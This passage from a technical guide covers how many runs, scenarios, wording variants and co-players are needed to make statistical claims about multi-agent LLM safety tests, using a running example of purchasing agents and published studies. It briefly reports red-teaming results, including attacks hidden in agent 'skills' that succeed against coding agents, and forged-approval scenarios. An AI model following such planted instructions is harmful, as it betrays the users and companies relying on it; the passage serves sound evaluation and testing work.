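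Suppose the purchasing agents make ten runs of the chair order and nine end safely. If a safe ending counts as a success, pass@5 is 100%, because any five of the ten runs include a safe one. But pass^5 is C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 126/252, or 50%. If the company places the order five times, the estimated chance of at least one unsafe deal is also 50%.

Pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, suits a safety claim when success means a safe outcome, because one unsafe contract is still a failure even if four others are safe. If success means that an attacker reaches the goal, the right measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. The value of k should match the number of uses or attacks that the claim covers.

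Bjarnason and colleagues report both measures for their coding agents:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate pass@5 or pass^5. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The actual values are much closer together because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. For the same reason, an average failure rate of 8% doesn't mean that five attempts at any given order will all be safe with probability 0.92⁵. The purchasing company needs at least five runs of each order to estimate pass^5, and many more to estimate it precisely.

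Shi and colleagues found a similar benefit from repeated attempts at long office tasks. Averaged across four models, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt on a scale that gives partial credit. If the attempts were attacks, an increase like this would be added risk that a test with one attempt per scenario would miss.

### Advice based on the intraclass correlation

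In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend 8 to 16 repeats per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They tested single agents on 165 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and on 50 from FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. For most models, they ran each question 64 times.

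Mustahsan and colleagues recommend running each question enough times for the estimate of the intraclass correlation to settle. Here, runs are grouped by question instead of agents being grouped by run, so a high value means that results vary more between questions than between repeated runs of the same question. On the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.428 with two runs per question, 0.313 with 32 and 0.304 with 64.

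A set of runs can be large enough to give a stable estimate of the correlation but too small to give a precise estimate of a failure rate. If the purchasing agents fail on the chair order 8% of the time, 16 runs give a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

The correlation can also mislead when one outcome is rare. On the hardest questions, the figures published by Mustahsan and colleagues imply a variance between runs of the same question of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o varied less from run to run because it nearly always failed, answering only 6.6% of the questions correctly. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher correlation, 0.629, as a sign that it is more consistent, but GPT-4o's results also differed little between questions, which lowers the correlation. For the same reason, a low correlation in a safety test where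 nearly every run is safe would not show that the agents are erratic.

### When repeats change little

Some studies find that repeating a test hardly changes the result. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks hidden in "skills", packages of instructions and files that an agent loads to do a particular job. Jin and colleagues ran the same 60 attack cases three times on one agent, Codex with the model GPT-5.4. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average success rate of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that their overall results are reasonably robust to chance.

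One run per case is enough to detect large differences. In their main results, which cover 155 cases, attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code with Opus-4.6 and 41.8% against Codex with GPT-5.5. Variation between runs is very unlikely to explain this 26-point gap, but it could easily explain the 2.7-point gap between Codex with GPT-5.5 and Codex with GPT-5.4.

The first two runs each had 25 successful attacks in 60 cases, but at least 12 cases had a different outcome the second time. That minimum comes from adding up the changes in all six groups of cases. For example, successful attacks rose from 2 to 6 of 10 in the group about data boundaries and fell from 4 to 1 of 10 in the group about compromised knowledge sources. These data can support a claim about the average attack success rate, but a claim that the agent resists a particular attack needs more repeats of that attack.

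Three runs are also too few to measure the variation well. The results are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 2 to 6.4 points. The upper limit is the most that chance would produce in 60 independent cases with this average.

### Sample size for comparing two failure rates

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new version of its agents fails in 5% of runs rather than 10%. With n runs of each version and failure rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the observed gap is

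√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. It fluctuates around the true gap, so to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 10% and 5%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475)/0.0025, or about 432 runs of each version. A common refinement, which uses the average of the two rates to set the significance threshold, gives 435. The other values in this table also come from the refined formula.

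| Failure rates to tell apart | Independent runs of each system |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 58 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,213 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,319 |

Halving the rate of a rare failure is harder to detect than halving the rate of a common one, because both versions produce so few failures to compare. Small tests can detect only extreme differences. With ten runs of each version, if one version never fails, the other must fail at least five times for a standard exact test to find a significant difference.

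The formula assumes independent runs. If the company runs each version in batches that share a server, and the design effect is 1.7, it needs about 740 runs per version instead of 435.

### Why no single number suits every claim

A claim that a failure can happen needs only one reproducible example. If the failure rate is about 8%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 114 runs, and estimating it to within 1 percentage point takes about 2,830. A claim about the training method also requires repeating the training, and more runs with one trained agent can't replace that.

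Even for one type of claim, the number of runs needed depends on a failure rate that the company doesn't know in advance. A small pilot test gives only a rough estimate. If 2 of 20 pilot runs fail, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is about 3% to 30%. Detecting that a new version halves the failure rate would take about 120 runs of each version if the current version's true rate is 30%, and about 1,530 if it is 3%.

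## Why more runs cannot replace more scenarios

If the company made all 1,530 runs of each version on the chair order, the result would apply only to that order. To make a claim about orders in general, the company has to divide its runs among several scenarios.

### The variance of an average over scenarios

A test runs each of M scenarios K times. Each scenario has its own true failure rate, the rate over an unlimited number of runs. These rates have a standard deviation of ω across scenarios. Within a scenario, single-run outcomes have a typical standard deviation of σ around that scenario's rate.

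Averaging K independent runs of one scenario divides σ² by K but leaves ω² as it is, because all K runs share the same scenario. The average for one scenario therefore has a variance of ω² + σ²/K. Averaging over M independently chosen scenarios divides this by M:

ω²/M + σ²/(MK)

The formula has the same form as the one for repeated trainings, and again more runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the company can do 1,200 runs, with ω = 0.2 and σ = 0.4. For a yes-or-no outcome, ω² + σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate, so p is about 28% here.

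| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.200 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.059 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.022 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.013 |

With 1,200 runs spread over 12 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 41%. Spreading the same 1,200 runs over 120 scenarios narrows it to about 23% to 32%. Unlimited runs of the 12 scenarios would lower the standard error only from 0.059 to 0.058. The company could match the precision of 1,200 runs of 12 scenarios by running 58 scenarios once each.

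The design effect gives the same answer when runs are grouped by scenario. The intraclass correlation is ω²/(ω² + σ²), or 0.2, so 12 scenarios provide no more information than 12/0.2 = 60 independent observations, however many times each is run. The correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues found on hard questions would lower this limit to 40 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-5.

The first few repeats help most. In an example from Miller, the success rates of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance within questions (σ²) is twice the variance between them (ω²). Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four answers cut it by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Each doubling of the number of questions halves the variance.

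Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove σ² without repeats, because it can move the variation from within questions to between them. In his example of a true-or-false test, a model that picks the right answer with probability 0.6 at normal temperature always picks it at temperature zero, and one that picks it with probability 0.4 never does. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers can no longer reduce the total variance.

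A new scenario costs more than a new run because someone has to write it and define what counts as a failure. If creating a scenario costs as much as c runs, the most precise test for a given budget runs each scenario about √c × σ/ω times. For c = 25 and the values above, this is 10 runs. The 12 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost as much as 1,500 runs. The same money would buy about 43 scenarios with 10 runs each and lower the standard error from 0.059 to 0.036.

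The company can calculate a standard error without knowing ω or σ. It can use the M scenario averages just as it would use run averages, and the result includes both terms. The estimate is rough when there are few scenarios. If the estimated standard deviation from 12 scenarios is 0.2, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.14 to 0.34.

### Comparing two systems on the same scenarios

Running two versions on the same scenarios cancels out the effect of some scenarios being harder for both, but how much the new version helps can still vary between scenarios. For example, the new version might sign fewer unsafe deals for furniture but more for software licences, so the measured improvement would depend on how many orders of each kind the test includes.

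Let ω_D be the standard deviation, across scenarios, of the true difference between the two versions' failure rates. If the rates of versions A and B have standard deviations ω_A and ω_B and correlation r, then ω_D² = ω_A² + ω_B² − 2rω_Aω_B. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect, with 5% significance and 80% power, is

δ = 2.80 × √[(ω_D² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/M]

The multiplier 2.80 is the same sum of 1.96 and 0.84 as before. More runs shrink the two σ² terms and leave ω_D²/M.

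If both versions have the values used above and r = 0.5, ω_D is also 0.2. With 12 scenarios and 100 runs of each per version, the smallest detectable difference is 16.8 percentage points. Unlimited runs of the same 12 scenarios would reduce it only to 16.2 points. Spreading the original 1,200 runs per version over 120 scenarios would reduce it to 6.9 points. The formula gives slightly too small a value when M is small, and an exact calculation for the 12 scenarios gives about 18.5 points.

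In Miller's example, a test has 198 questions, and going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. Miller uses 1/9 for ω_D², but the correlation of 0.5 he assumes between the two models makes it 1/12. With the corrected value, the minimum detectable effect is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 with ten, and his other example needs 727 questions instead of 969.

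More runs can replace more scenarios only if the new version lowers the failure rate by the same number of points in every scenario. ω_D would then be zero, and the company could detect a difference of 4.6 points with 12 scenarios of 100 runs each. But it would have to test many scenarios to find out whether the reduction is the same in all of them.

### Fixed and sampled scenarios

Whether the term ω²/M belongs in the confidence interval depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the 12 scenarios in the test, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty, because anyone who repeated the test would use the same 12. The standard error is then σ/√(MK), or 0.012, and the interval is 25% to 30%. If the claim treats the 12 scenarios as a sample of orders in general, the term is included and the interval is 15% to 41%. Statisticians call the scenarios a fixed factor in the first case and a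 random factor in the second. NIST makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

In some intermediate cases, the scenarios are a sample from a finite list. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built a 496-task test from parts of seven existing benchmarks, including 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. To analyze whether agents improve when they work longer, they define the population as the full benchmark and treat the tested tasks as a random sample from it. They calculate the change in success rate for each task, then resample the tasks, not the individual runs, to get a confidence bound.

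For a random sample of M scenarios from a list of N, the first term of the variance becomes (1 − M/N) × ω²/M. This term disappears when the test covers the whole list, and more runs are then enough to make the estimate precise. But the claim applies only to scenarios on the list. A complete test of SWE-Bench-Verified cannot establish with certainty how a system handles software faults outside it.

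Psychologists debated this problem in the 1970s. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and shows the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample and the words as fixed. A significant result meant that other people would probably show the same difference with the same 40 words. But the experimenter's conclusion was about nouns and verbs in general, and these 20 nouns might have been more familiar than these 20 verbs. Testing 5,000 people would not have ruled this out. Herbert Clark named the mistake in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, and called for tests that treat both people and words as samples.

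The people in this example correspond to repeated runs and the words to scenarios. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind to measure how often different tests give false positives. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among only the people or only the words gave at least ten times as many false positives as they should have. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the words differed little, so they would miss some real effects. A company that treats its scenarios as a sample also risks missing real effects if all its scenarios are about equally hard.

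*How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 1999) says that Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed language and memory experiments, but has also been misunderstood. However, differences between words matter much less when experimenters match the words carefully or use every word in both conditions. Running both versions of the purchasing agents on the same scenarios has the same benefit, but it does not remove the variation measured by ω_D.

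### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

One objection to Clark's argument is that the formula ω²/M assumes the scenarios are a random sample, but an employee of the company probably wrote them. Nobody has a list of all possible orders to draw from, and Miller's super-population is explicitly hypothetical.

The objection is correct that an interval from hand-written scenarios covers only scenarios like them, roughly those the same people would have written if they had continued in the same way. If they never thought to include an order in a foreign currency, the interval doesn't cover such orders, however many scenarios they wrote.

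The term should still be included. Without it, the interval shrinks from 15–41% to 25–30%, although the company has learned nothing more about future orders. The wider interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty for a claim about orders in general.

If the company has records of 9,000 past orders, it can do better by picking 120 at random and turning them into scenarios. The interval then applies to past orders, and to future orders to the extent that they resemble past ones. Past orders may contain no forged approvals, so the company should still write some dangerous scenarios by hand. It should report those results separately, because a combined average would depend on how many dangerous scenarios it happened to write.

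Weights can correct a known imbalance between the test scenarios and real use. Suppose half the scenarios involve a new seller, but only 5% of real orders do. If the agents fail in 40% of runs with new sellers and 4% of runs with familiar ones, the plain average failure rate is 22%, but weighting by the real proportions gives 5.8%.

### Near-copies of one template

Testers often produce many scenarios with little effort by filling in a template or asking a language model for variations on an example. The company might make 20 versions of each of six templates by changing the product, quantity and price. It would then have 120 scenarios, but the agents' failures may depend mostly on the template. If the agents accept a forged approval for chairs, they will probably accept one for desks.

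Suppose three-quarters of the variance between scenarios, 0.03 of the 0.04, comes from differences between templates and the rest from differences between versions of the same template. With 10 runs of each version, the variance of the average is

0.03/6 + 0.01/120 + 0.16/1,200 ≈ 0.0052

and the standard error is 0.072. That is more than three times the 0.022 for 120 unrelated scenarios, and worse than the 0.059 for 12 unrelated ones.

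Miller measured this effect in existing tests, using Anthropic's models. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and grouping the translations of each problem raises it to 1.62. The 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping by passage triples the standard error. In RACE-H, another reading test, grouping raises it by only 10%, so related questions don't always reduce precision much.

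Anthropic advises grouping results by the unit that the test's designers chose at random, such as the passage of text. For the purchasing company, that unit is the template, so the company should calculate the standard error from the six template averages, again using the t-distribution.

Scenarios are harder to group when their common origin isn't visible. A thousand scenarios that a language model wrote from one prompt may have different names and settings but the same plot. The tester should count scenarios as one group if they share the event that could cause the failure, such as a forged approval that arrives after the price is agreed.

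### The same persona in three formats

The tester also chooses the wording and layout of the text that presents a scenario to the agents. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much this choice matters. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The instructions gave each copy the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a prose paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They ran each condition 30 times with each of four models and treated the run as the unit of analysis.

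Changing the persona from prose to bullets lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, about 77 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

A fuller study by the same group, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives nearly the same figures and adds the results for the table format:

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to bullets | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
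|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

DeepSeek's 1-point change therefore applies to one pair of formats, and a tester who compared only prose and bullets would have underestimated its sensitivity to format. Which formats have similar effects also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 responded to the table almost as it did to prose, while Gemini responded to it as it did to bullets.

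GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% with a prose persona to 23.0% with a bulleted one, a gap too large to be explained by chance (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3 points). A study that used only the prose persona could have made 30,000 runs and reported, with a very narrow interval, that GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperates.

The wording changed along with the format. The prose version includes "while staying competitive" in an instruction to gain an advantage, but the bullet list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive", which may have a stronger effect. That line can't be the whole explanation, because the table also contains it and barely changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. The software also counted an answer as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would have appeared to reduce cooperation.

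The effect of format on cooperation depended on the opponent. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, switching from prose to bullets shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. The shift was also larger between copies of Claude and of Gemini, but for DeepSeek it shrank from 10 points to 1. Part of the growth may have occurred because both players received the new format in the games between copies, while only one did in the games against programs. Still, a tester can't predict a team's sensitivity to wording by testing one agent alone.

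Other changes mattered less. Describing defection as exploiting the other player raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, although this wording arguably changes the meaning too. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points. For Gemini, the largest difference was 14 points, but it was not statistically significant, so 30 runs per condition were too few to tell whether these changes to the history affect its cooperation.

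The smaller effects were also less consistent between the two studies. Both simulated a social network of 100 agents and measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly agents preferred to interact with others who shared their opinion. In the first study, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised this measure by 0.030, which was significant before any correction for the number of tests. Making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the second study, the number of posts changed the measure by only 0.001, but the frequency of activity changed it significantly, by 0.068.

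The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments used one persona and one set of payoffs, so they count as a single scenario. They show that a change of format can greatly change how a multi-agent system behaves. Measuring how large the effect usually is, or establishing that bullet lists generally make agents less cooperative, would take many personas and many games.

### Varying wording and format

Format adds another term to the variance. If every scenario uses the same F formats, and the average failure rate varies between formats with a standard deviation of φ, the term is φ²/F. Adding runs or scenarios does not reduce it. A test with one format cannot estimate φ, so the tester cannot tell from the results whether the term is large.

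GPT-5.2's cooperation rates with the three persona formats were 98%, 23% and 97%, which average 73% with a standard deviation of 43 points. If the three formats are a sample of all reasonable ways to write the persona, the standard error of that average is 25 points, even with unlimited runs.

The company can vary the format without adding runs. Instead of running each of its 120 scenarios ten times with identical text, it could write ten versions of the instructions and use each once per scenario, which would reduce the φ² term to φ²/10. Or it could write new instructions for every scenario. Differences in wording would then be part of the variation between scenarios, and averaging over the 120 scenarios would reduce the error from both.

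The company may object that it will use only one set of instructions, so results for other versions are irrelevant. This is again the choice between fixed and sampled factors, and the objection is sound for the company's own instructions. The company should test the exact text it will use and limit its claim to that text. If an engineer later turns the paragraph about the spending limit into a bullet list, the old result no longer covers the system, and the company has to repeat the test.

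But besides their instructions, the purchasing agents read messages from sellers, who choose their own wording and layout. The agents then pass the contents on to one another. The company can't hold this text constant, so a claim about real orders has to treat both the sellers and their wording as sampled.

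## How results depend on the other agents

Some sellers bargain hard, some give in early and some lie, and each of these habits can change how often the purchasing agents fail. An agent's co-players are part of its environment, so replacing them changes the test even if the order, the rules and the agents under test stay the same.

A model's failure rate can depend heavily on its co-player. In the game of Chicken, two players each choose whether to dare or swerve, and both do worst if both dare. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten language models play this and four other games against one another. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. If mutual daring counts as failure, the 8B version would therefore fail in about 92% (0.96²) of rounds against a copy of itself and in none against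 either of the other two versions.

### Held-out co-players

Developers often improve agents by testing them with a convenient set of partners, such as copies of the same agents or a few simulated users. The agents may come to rely on those partners' habits. Testing with held-out co-players, which the developers did not use while building the system, can reveal this. If failures become more common than with the familiar partners, the earlier result depended on those partners.

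The purchasing company could ask an outside team to write ten new sellers and hide them from its engineers until the final test. As with hand-written scenarios, the result would cover only the kinds of sellers the team thinks of.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a large set of tests built around held-out co-players. Each test scenario combines a "substrate", the physical part of a game, with a "background population" of co-players. Agents can train in the substrate without limit, but they meet the background population only in the test. A drop in their score therefore points to the unfamiliar co-players rather than the substrate. The 2021 version had 21 substrates, with 2 to 16 players each, and about 85 test scenarios.

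Melting Pot tests agents both as the majority and as the minority in a group. Leibo and colleagues explain this design with the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the background population, which tests whether they can still work together when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, the background population is larger, and the agents under test have to adapt to how it already behaves. In a third mode, universalization, every participant is a copy of one agent.

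*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a berry-growing game that shows what visitor mode measures. Berries ripen faster when most plants have the same colour. In two of the test scenarios, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve co-players, who tend to plant green berries in one scenario and red in the other. An agent that always plants red would fit in well with the red planters but slow the harvest among the green ones. A tester who used only the red planters couldn't tell whether the agent had adapted to its co-players or simply planted its favourite colour.

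Many agents in the 2021 study did well with their training partners and badly with unfamiliar ones. Leibo and colleagues trained "prosocial" versions of their algorithms, which maximised the whole group's reward. In two coordination games, two of these versions scored about as well as the selfish versions in training, but scored closer to a random player in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so co-players that defected could exploit them. A safety test with only cooperative partners would have missed this weakness.

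Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 test scenarios, and it allows players to have different roles. In 2021, V-MPO had the best average score of the three main algorithms and A3C had the worst, but in the 2022 results for Melting Pot 2.0, a revised A3C came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component they added to A3C to rescale rewards, but they had also added scenarios and changed the computing setup. The new co-players may have contributed to the reversal, but the results don't show how much.

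A set of 250 test scenarios is a broad sample for a claim about social games in general, but it includes only about five scenarios per substrate, which is a small sample for a claim about any particular game.

### The Concordia contest

In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to language-model agents. They report on a 2024 contest with 197 participants, in which 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents played in five text-based settings: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and competing on a reality show. All the entries used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the software around it.

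During development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios with co-players written by the organisers. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios with new co-players, in both resident and visitor modes. Most co-players were open to cooperation, but the organisers added some that were not, to see whether the agents would adapt.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios. Unlike in Melting Pot, the drop can't be attributed to the co-players alone, because the scenarios changed too.

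The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, which measure relative strength. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Agent | Rating in the first evaluation | Rating against the other finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
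| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The leader of the first evaluation came last, behind the baseline. Three other ranking methods put it fourth of six, and all of them gave the same new winner. Chance may explain part of the reversal. By the standard Elo formula, the leader's initial 24-point advantage over taehun_cgcal implied a win rate of only about 53% against that agent, and Smith and colleagues warn that Elo ratings are sensitive to noise when differences are small. But taehun_cgcal finished 128 points ahead, which implies a win rate of about 68%, so a change of opponents probably mattered too.

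The average score of 0.426 has a reported standard error of 0.005, which is far too small for a claim about cooperation in general. Average scores varied widely across the 14 scenarios, from low values in most to nearly 0.9 in one. If the scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for a wider population of scenarios would be 0.2/√14, or about 0.053. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios cover only some of the situations agents may meet. The contest also can't show how the agents would behave with partners that run on other models.

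### Ten models and eight shared opponents

Mammadli and colleagues measured how many runs and opponents a comparison between models needs. They tested ten models from four families, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair played 300 single-round runs of each game, with different seeds. The scores measure success in the game, not safety, but the same statistics apply to failure rates.

Different models did best in different games. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score in Cournot Duopoly, where two firms decide how much to produce, but the second-lowest in Chicken.

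Mammadli and colleagues compared models in pairs, using each pair's results against the eight other models. They applied Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect, with opponents in place of scenarios. In the games where the models could be told apart, the share of detectable differences levelled off near 150 seeds. In some games, the models could not be told apart even with all 300 seeds.

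This levelling off means that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of opponents, not that 150 seeds are enough. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 10 points across opponents, and each model's score against a given opponent has a standard deviation of 30 points across runs.

| Opponents | Runs against each | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
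| 8 | 20 | 13.6 points |
| 8 | 150 | 10.5 points |
| 8 | 300 | 10.2 points |
| 8 | Unlimited | 9.9 points |
| 16 | 150 | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 24 | 3.7 points |

With eight opponents, the smallest detectable difference cannot fall below 2.80/√8, or 0.99, times the standard deviation between opponents, however many runs are made against each. That floor is 9.9 points here, or nearly 12 by an exact calculation for such a small group. Doubling the runs per opponent from 150 to 300 lowers the smallest detectable difference by only 0.3 points, but using the same 2,400 runs per model on 16 opponents lowers it by 3.1. The floor disappears only if the claim is limited to these eight opponents.

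Eight opponents may also provide less evidence than eight independent ones would, because models from the same family can behave similarly. The Granite models' play in Chicken shows that they don't always do so.

Mammadli and colleagues also checked how many seeds are needed to rank each pair of models in the same order as the full results. Reaching 95% agreement took 20 seeds in Cournot Duopoly and 200 in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields. Nearly all the models spread their troops evenly in Colonel Blotto, and all averaged between 48.5 and 50.6 points out of 100, so there was little difference between them to detect. These seed counts are probably too low, because the smaller batches came from the same 300 seeds as the full results. Agreement with the full results also doesn't show that the order would be the same against new opponents.

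### Intervals from a single run

In later experiments, Mammadli and colleagues tested "selectors", programs that choose which of the ten models plays each round and learn from the results. To limit costs, they ran only one seed per matchup, with 300 rounds each. Against the ten fixed models in Cournot Duopoly, the best selector scored 39.4 ± 1.4.

One run per matchup can't show how much the result would vary if the selector started again. Mammadli and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the interval, but its width is what one would expect if they treated all 3,000 rounds as separate observations. That would imply a standard deviation of about 39 points between rounds, which is plausible on a 100-point scale.

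The fixed opponents keep no memory of earlier rounds, but the selector does. If a strong model happens to do badly early on, the selector may avoid it for many rounds. The rounds are then correlated, like the messages in one run of the purchasing agents. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect for 300 rounds is about 16, so the interval should be four times as wide as it would be for independent rounds.

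The size of the correlation could change some of the conclusions. When selectors played one another, a simple learning method scored 72.4 ± 0.8 on a measure that combines success and cost, and a version that forgets old rounds scored 65.9 ± 0.7. With a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on this 6.5-point gap is about 4.3, so the gap remains significant. If the correlation is 0.2, the margin is about 8.3 and the gap could be due to chance. The experiment can't show which value is closer to the truth.

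The narrow intervals therefore describe the average of the runs that took place. For a claim about how a selector usually performs, it would be safer to calculate the interval by treating each matchup's average score as one observation.

### Counting combinations of agents

The number of cases grows much faster when every party can choose its agent. Suppose a buyer, a seller and a shipping company negotiate a delivery, and each uses one of five agents. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. If each of p parties can choose from k agents, there are kᵖ combinations. A sixth agent available to all three parties would add 91 combinations.

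Game theorists record such results in a payoff table, which lists the average outcome for each party in every combination. With 125 combinations and 3 parties, the table has 375 entries. An outcome can be any score between 0 and 1. In a safety test, it might be 1 if the party ends up with an unsafe deal and 0 if it doesn't.

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, calculate how many runs such a table needs. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any independent outcomes between 0 and 1. The probability that the average of n outcomes differs from the true average by ε or more is at most

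2e^(−2nε²)

The probability that at least one of L entries is off by this much is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, or 2Le^(−2nε²). Requiring this sum to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2L/δ)/(2ε²)

Estimating all 375 entries to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes ln(15,000)/0.005, or about 1,924, runs per combination. Each run gives an outcome for all three parties, so the whole table takes 125 × 1,924 = 240,500 runs.

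Tuyls and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success instead of adding the probabilities of error, which gives 1,919 runs. (Their printed formula omits a factor of 2 and would give 1,780, but their worked example includes that factor.) Multiplying assumes that the errors in different entries are independent. The three parties' outcomes come from the same runs, so their errors may not be independent, and adding is safer because it doesn't need that assumption.

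A single entry would need 738 runs, so guaranteeing all 375 at once multiplies the runs per combination by only 2.6. The total is large mainly because there are so many combinations. An error of 0.05 is too large for checking a 1% limit on failures, and reducing it to 0.005 would take about 24 million runs.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcomes possible, so fewer runs are enough when failures are rare. But published tables often fall far short of any such standard. In a comparison of three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, Tuyls and colleagues had between 63 and 133 games per pairing. They could guarantee only a 78% probability that all the win rates were within 15 percentage points of their true values.

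Errors in the table affect conclusions about incentives. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every entry is within ε of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated table is an approximate equilibrium of the real game, where no party can gain more than 2ε by switching. The bound is 2ε because the table may overstate a party's current payoff by ε and understate the alternative by ε. If ε is 0.05, a seller may gain up to 0.10 from cheating even when the estimated table shows no gain.

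A claim about the average over all combinations requires far fewer runs. If the company draws a random combination for each run, 738 runs are enough to estimate one party's average failure rate to within 5 percentage points. But a combination that always fails would add only 0.8 points to this average, so this test could easily miss it.

### Reducing the number of runs

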